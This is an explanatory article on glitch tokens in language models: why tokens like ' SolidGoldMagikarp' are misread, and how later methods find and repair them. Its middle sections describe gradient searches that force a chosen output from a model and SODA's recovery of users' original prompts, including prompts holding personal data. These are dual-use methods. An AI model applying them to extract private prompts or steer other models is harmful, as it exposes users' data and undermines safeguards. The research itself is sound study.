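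GPT2-xl did much better than GPT2-small and GPT-J on the copying test, which is relevant to both ideas. A commenter suggested that separate input and output matrices make rare tokens harder to copy, presumably because the model has to learn which output vector belongs to which input vector. That could explain GPT-J's poor result, but GPT2-small has a shared matrix and did about as badly. Closeness to the centroid fits all three results. A better test would compare tokens near the centroid with tokens far from it within one model, so that size and training were the same.

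### Could a central position make a token unsayable?

One reader looked for a reason why the central position that made these tokens hubs might also keep a model from writing them. Suppose a token's output vector e₀ lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, with positive weights that sum to 1:

e₀ = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ

Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores:

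h · e₀ = a₁(h · e₁) + … + aₙ(h · eₙ)

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. So, apart from exact ties, some other token always has a higher score than e₀, and the model never picks e₀ at temperature 0.

The reader could not directly compute which tokens lie inside the cloud, so they drew 3 million random directions and recorded which GPT-J embedding had the highest dot product with each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 (1%) never came first, including 85 of the 133 glitch tokens (64%). When the reader replaced the embeddings with random vectors, every vector came first at least 16 times.

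The result confirms that many glitch tokens have an unusual position, but it doesn't show that this position stops models from writing them. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Of these, 72 never came first either, yet GPT models write them all the time. A working model's internal vectors don't point in random directions. The proof is also about output vectors, but the reader seems to have used GPT-J's input embeddings, which are a separate matrix.

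Vector geometry has also been a poor guide to which word a model substitutes for a glitch token. One commenter used dot products between GPT2-small's output vectors to predict that the model would answer " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "pioneer" or "pioneers". The glitch tokens did turn out to be hard to produce, but the fragment " pione" did not appear in their place.

### Gaps and wrong words

How a model reads these tokens as input better explains many of the answers. When a reader asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?" and then told it to repeat the question, it replied "What is?" Told to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7", and in "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans" it changed " Mechdragon" to "person". In each case it treated the token as a gap and either left it out or filled it from the context. If a model reads the token as a gap, "I can't hear you" is also a fairly sensible answer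 to a request to repeat it.

Other tokens seem to have had a definite but wrong meaning. A commenter asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate". So the model already treated the token as something like "distribute" when it processed the prompt, and didn't merely fail to write the name. For " gmaxwell", however, it correctly listed "Bitcoin" and "Cryptocurrency". This is the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, so the token had evidently had some useful training.

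### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0 a model picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins found that many glitch tokens "reliably break determinism" in GPT-3, and guessed that rounding errors were the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may not always use the same order.

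Such errors matter only if the two most likely tokens are almost tied. If their probabilities are 40.0% and 39.8%, a tiny shift can swap them, and everything after that point may differ. Rumbelow and Watkins supposed that an unfamiliar token left the model with many nearly equal options. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, which would fit a near-tie after "You are".

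Another commenter reported that the fault was not limited to glitch tokens. The probabilities of likely tokens also varied by about 1% between calls on ordinary prompts, which the commenter attributed to low-precision arithmetic at OpenAI. The two explanations are compatible, because the variation may have been present everywhere and become visible where the leading candidates were close. Rumbelow and Watkins did not publish the competing probabilities, which would have shown whether this was so.

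### Do the eerie answers mean anything?

Watkins later studied the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" at length. The first is almost certainly the username of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, yet GPT-3 connected it with gods and often replaced it with " Leilan". Asked for a story about " petertodd" and "ertodd", it wrote about two brothers, "Leilan and Leilan". GPT-3 usually portrayed " Leilan" as a moon goddess who protects the Earth, although the Puzzle & Dragons character of that name is a fire-dragon warrior. Watkins suspected that fan fiction had contributed to this, as had confusion with the goddess Ishtar through Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria.

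Another reader gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a "coded language" that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence with a translation. The model wrote about a powerful entity spreading its own code through the universe. When the reader sent the same prompt without any tokens, the model wrote about a "sentient being" striving to reach its "highest potential", so the grandeur had come from the wording of the prompt. The reader had begun to find the results alarming, but now thought it much more likely that the apparent meaning was imaginary.

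This control does not account for everything Watkins found. When asked for a poem about " petertodd", ChatGPT often wrote about itself. When Watkins left a real blank in place of the token, ChatGPT instead asked what was missing or wrote forced verse about emptiness, so the token did have an effect of its own.

However, a token always supplies the same vector, so the model should give similar answers even if the token has no hidden meaning. Several Puzzle & Dragons tokens come from the names of gods, but the model also associated " attRot", a variable from Kerbal Space Program, with deities, which nothing in its origin suggests. GPT-3 may have tended to write about gods whenever it received a poorly trained token that looked like a name. To test this, Watkins would have had to run the same prompts with invented names and other rare tokens, and count how often gods appeared.

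## How well do later methods find prompts and faulty tokens?

Since 2023, researchers have built prompt searches with measured success rates and programs that find glitch tokens without manual screening. Most of these methods still use gradients. They differ from the "Backwards" search mainly in how they map from embedding space back to real tokens.

### Bringing real tokens into the search

"Backwards" replaced its embeddings with real tokens only at the end. Wen, Jain and colleagues, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), used real tokens at every step. Their program keeps a set of freely moving embeddings, finds the real tokens nearest to them, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to move the embeddings.

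This helps with the invented example of " river" and " stone". Two steps of size 0.25 take the free embedding from " river" to (0.5, 0.5), where " stone" is the nearest token. The gradient at " stone" is (8, 0), so the next step moves the embedding two units to the left, where " river" is nearest again. The search therefore moves away from " stone", which is a bad choice, before it ends.

Wen and colleagues tested this on pictures, searching for eight-token prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given image. On one collection of web images, the similarity score was 0.697 out of a maximum of 1. A rival tool scored 0.707 but needed about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of phrases. One prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of the picture, alongside "ecuador" and "prevmaverick". These scores measure likeness, not how often the method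 would get an exact sentence out of a language model.

Evolutionary prompt optimisation, a method from 2024, aims to produce readable prompts. It uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tries many of them at random and keeps the best, penalising text to which the model assigns a low probability. One team used it to study features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that respond to particular subjects. For GPT-2, it found prompts that activated features more strongly than any of 24,576 text samples. The team had thought that one feature in another model concerned prohibition, but dropped that interpretation because the prompts were mostly about meetings. They said that "Backwards" had needed a lot of tuning and that its prompts had not been very sensible. They gave no success rate for their own method either.

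### Recovering the original prompt

A prompt that produces a given output may not be the one the user typed. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The model produced "You should be ashamed of yourself" in response to both "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and a string of gibberish. Either prompt is enough for someone who only wants that output, but an investigator who wants to know what the user asked needs the original.

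Their algorithm, SODA, searches for the original prompt. It gives every token in the vocabulary an adjustable weight at each position in the prompt, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. After each step, SODA takes the token with the largest weight at each position and runs the model on that real prompt. If the output matches, the search stops. Otherwise, it continues, slightly shrinking the numbers underlying the weights at every step and periodically restarting the optimiser.

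The main test used 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens on TinyStories-33M.

| Method | What it knows about the output | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | All logits for the next token | 79.5% |
| Search through embeddings | All logits for the next token | 24.6% |
| GCG, which swaps real tokens | All logits for the next token | 11.8% |
| A network trained to guess prompts | All logits for the next token | 3.9% |
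| SODA | The text of 25 output tokens | 3.6% |

The embedding search is the closest of these to "Backwards", but here it had to match every logit, not just make one token probable. Token weights alone did no better than embeddings, at 23.4%. The improvement came from combining the weights with the shrinking, the restarts and a change to the optimiser.

SODA depends heavily on the logits, which chatbots rarely reveal. For prompts of up to three tokens, it recovered 99.9% from the logits for a single output token, but only 16.7% from 100 tokens of plain text. It also struggles with longer prompts. SODA recovered none of a set of prompts of 15 to 25 tokens containing personal data, and only 3% of the private tokens in them. Even with five random tokens, it recovered just 42.4% on Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model with a vocabulary three times the size. Ordinary text was easier than random tokens,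 and SODA recovered 95.7% on children's stories like those in the model's training data.

### Finding any prompt that works

In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) object that exact matching counts a working prompt as a failure if it differs from the original. Like Rumbelow and Watkins, they start from a target output and aim to find any prompt that produces it.

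Their method also gives each token a weight, but adds random noise g to the scores z before converting them:

p_k = exp((z_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_v exp((z_v + g_v)/τ)

The noise makes the search try different tokens. A low τ puts nearly all the weight on one token, and a high τ spreads it over many. The program learns a separate τ for each position, which turned out to be the most important part of the design. It also uses the single-pass shortcut that a reader suggested to Rumbelow in 2023.

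Denamganaï and Subr tested 25 targets of 20 tokens on each of two models. Some targets were text the model would readily write, while others consisted of tokens it ranked about 21st at each step. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, the results were perfect on one model and nearly perfect on the other. The 10-token prompts they list reproduced 24 of the 25 targets exactly on a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but only 2 on one with 135 million, where the average match was 39%.

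They also checked whether the prompts simply contained the target, which had been a weakness of the " 74" experiment with the 2023 method. The overlap was well below 20%. However, the successful prompts are extremely unnatural. The larger model gave them a lower probability than they would have if each token were picked uniformly at random from its vocabulary. A developer can use such prompts to find out whether a model could ever produce a given sentence, but they are much less useful for finding out what would lead it to do so in ordinary use.

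### Finding glitch tokens in the weights

Distance from the centroid had failed as a general test for glitch tokens, so Land and Bartolo chose a better reference point. Most vocabularies contain some unused tokens, such as placeholders for later additions. For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of these tokens and look for other tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. This works no matter where the vectors of untrained tokens cluster.

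For models with separate matrices, they usually just measure the length of each input embedding. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step. An embedding that is never used gets no updates to counteract this, so it ends up close to zero.

They then prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. If the model gives a token a probability below 1% even when the prompt strongly calls for repeating it, they count the token as under-trained. To check how much this shortcut misses, they tested almost the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. The full test found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were among the most suspicious 2%.

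Their counts also fit the under-training explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset, had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo used nearly the same tokenizer with different training data and had well over 100. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a much broader definition. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token after a single failure. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies. Some are ordinary words. For instance, Llama2-13b-chat changed the German "wurden" to "werden", and GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word. Glitch tokens also made up more than 2% of the text in three widely used datasets, which would be hard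 to explain if most of them were rare.

Li and colleagues noticed, as Rumbelow and Watkins had, that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, and built a tool called GlitchHunter that uses this clustering to find them. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests them for glitch tokens. It then keeps the suspicious clusters, rebuilds the network from them and repeats until nothing changes. GlitchHunter used 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

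### GlitchMiner: searching for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, brought the two lines of work together by using a gradient search to find glitch tokens. They expected a model to be unsure of its answer when asked to repeat one. They measured this uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one next token, 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two tokens and 2.3 when it splits it equally among ten. GlitchMiner measures entropy by prompting the model to repeat a token and supplying the start of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the token itself should come next.

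The search goes like this:

1. Start from one token c and find the 32 nearest tokens that are still untested.
2. Estimate the entropy of each neighbour t from the gradient at c: H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c).
3. Test the eight with the highest estimates, using three differently worded requests. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails all three.
4. Compute the actual entropy of these eight, and continue from the highest.

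Suppose c has an entropy of 3, the gradient is (2, −1), and a neighbour lies (0.1, −0.2) away. The estimate is 3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.4, which the program calculates without running the model on the neighbour. Such estimates become unreliable over longer distances, because the gradient describes the slope only at c. When Wu and colleagues enlarged or removed the neighbourhood, GlitchMiner found fewer glitch tokens. All the candidates are real tokens, so the search never has to convert an embedding that lies between tokens into a real one.

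They compared the three methods on ten models. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates for five of these models, and the average for all ten.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
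| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found about 11% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's much simpler method. Nearly four fifths of that lead comes from the first three models in the table, and on several others the two methods were almost level. The simpler method can be better for a quick scan. Among the first 1,000 candidates on Llama-3.1, it found 664 glitch tokens and GlitchMiner found 568.

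The comparison counts the tokens each method found but doesn't measure the share it missed. GlitchMiner could overlook tokens that a model misreads with confidence. For example, ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", which suggests low entropy. The test may also be too strict, because it requires the model's first output token to be the tested token. A model that wrote the same string correctly in smaller tokens would fail.

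### GlitchPatch: repairing tokens without changing the model

ChatGPT could repeat "rawdownload" when the tokenizer happened to split it into " raw" and "download". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to repair glitch tokens. In its example, a model given "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts, although the name belongs to an icon library. The model answered correctly when given the string with a space after "fort".

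Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can repair it, but Tang and colleagues found that this increased the total number of faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, which are far more numerous. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

GlitchPatch therefore leaves the tokenizer alone. After the tokenizer has processed a text, GlitchPatch looks for known glitch tokens and replaces each with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. Most of the work happens beforehand, when the program chooses the replacements. It lists the possible ways to spell the string, ranks them by how often the model fails on their parts, and tries the best eight in full. Each has to pass three basic tests and then gets a score from twelve more:

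U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

Here "fixed" is the number of failed tests that the model now passes, "broken" is the number of passed tests that it now fails, "passed" is the number it passed originally, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. A replacement must score above 0.05. If the model originally passed four tests, a replacement that fixes six, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, so the program rejects it. If it broke none, it would score 0.495. The winning replacement must then pass four further tests.

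Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. They used the repeating, spelling and counting tasks as set out in the earlier *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.5% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. This reduced the faulty share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal token got worse, because by design GlitchPatch never replaces them. GlitchPatch slowed the models by less than 0.1% on average.

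Earlier repair methods change how the model works internally. GlitchProber, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), corrects unusual internal values while the model runs. GlitchCleaner, by Fan, Li and Li (2026), adds small components that switch on when needed. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, GlitchProber repaired 24.6% of glitch tokens and GlitchCleaner repaired 70.7%, but the methods' own papers report 50.1% and 86.9%. The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain GlitchProber's lower figure, because it did no better when only the repetition task counted. The ranking therefore needs confirmation from a team with no method in the comparison.

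The share of faulty tokens also depends greatly on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama3 8B, while Tang and colleagues count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of these must be fairly mild. GlitchPatch does not replace the worst tokens, those that fail all twelve scoring tests in their original form, so every token it repaired had passed at least one test.

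Results on more practical tasks were also more modest. When the models had to answer questions about names containing glitch tokens, copy them exactly or complete code with them, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. It still suits a company that doesn't want to alter a tested model, but the company has to rebuild the list of replacements whenever it changes the model's weights. Building the list took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight powerful processors.

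### Do current models still have glitch tokens?

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, but the problem soon returned with other tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 use a newer tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo answered "justice" when asked to repeat " davidjl". In June 2023, users found that GPT-4 also misread this token.

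The newer vocabulary also has its own glitch tokens, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model before GPT-4o failed on many of them. GPT-4o uses another tokenizer, and its faulty tokens include phrases that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. But replacing a tokenizer gets rid of the old faults. Some tokens that confused Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which seems to use a different tokenizer.

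Testers found glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in January 2025. For newer models, the best evidence is Tang and colleagues' full test of Qwen3.8-27B, in which 11.9% of the vocabulary failed at least one task. They also cite reports on GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The GPT-5 report is a 2025 analysis of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The GPT-6 report is a user's bug report about endless repetition, which can have causes other than a glitch token.

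### Identifying a model by its mistakes

Glitch tokens can also provide evidence of where a model came from. In February 2023 a researcher used them to match several of OpenAI's instruction-following GPT-3 models to their base models, since each pair reacted to the tokens in similar ways. This makes sense if the tokens are also rare in the later training, because that training then hardly changes how the model processes them, as with "嘉祺".

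Land and Bartolo used a similar test on models from the French company Mistral. A leak had suggested that its "medium" model was based on Meta's Llama2 70B. The model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama2 models. This supports the suspicion, but an unrelated model could fail on some of the same strings if it used the same tokenizer.

Li and colleagues found that the lists of glitch tokens for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which share a tokenizer, overlapped by 65%. The overlap between Llama2-13b-chat and Vicuna-13b, a fine-tuned Llama model, was only 42%. A match is more convincing if two models give the same wrong answer, such as "distribute", because a shared tokenizer alone would not lead them both to choose that word.
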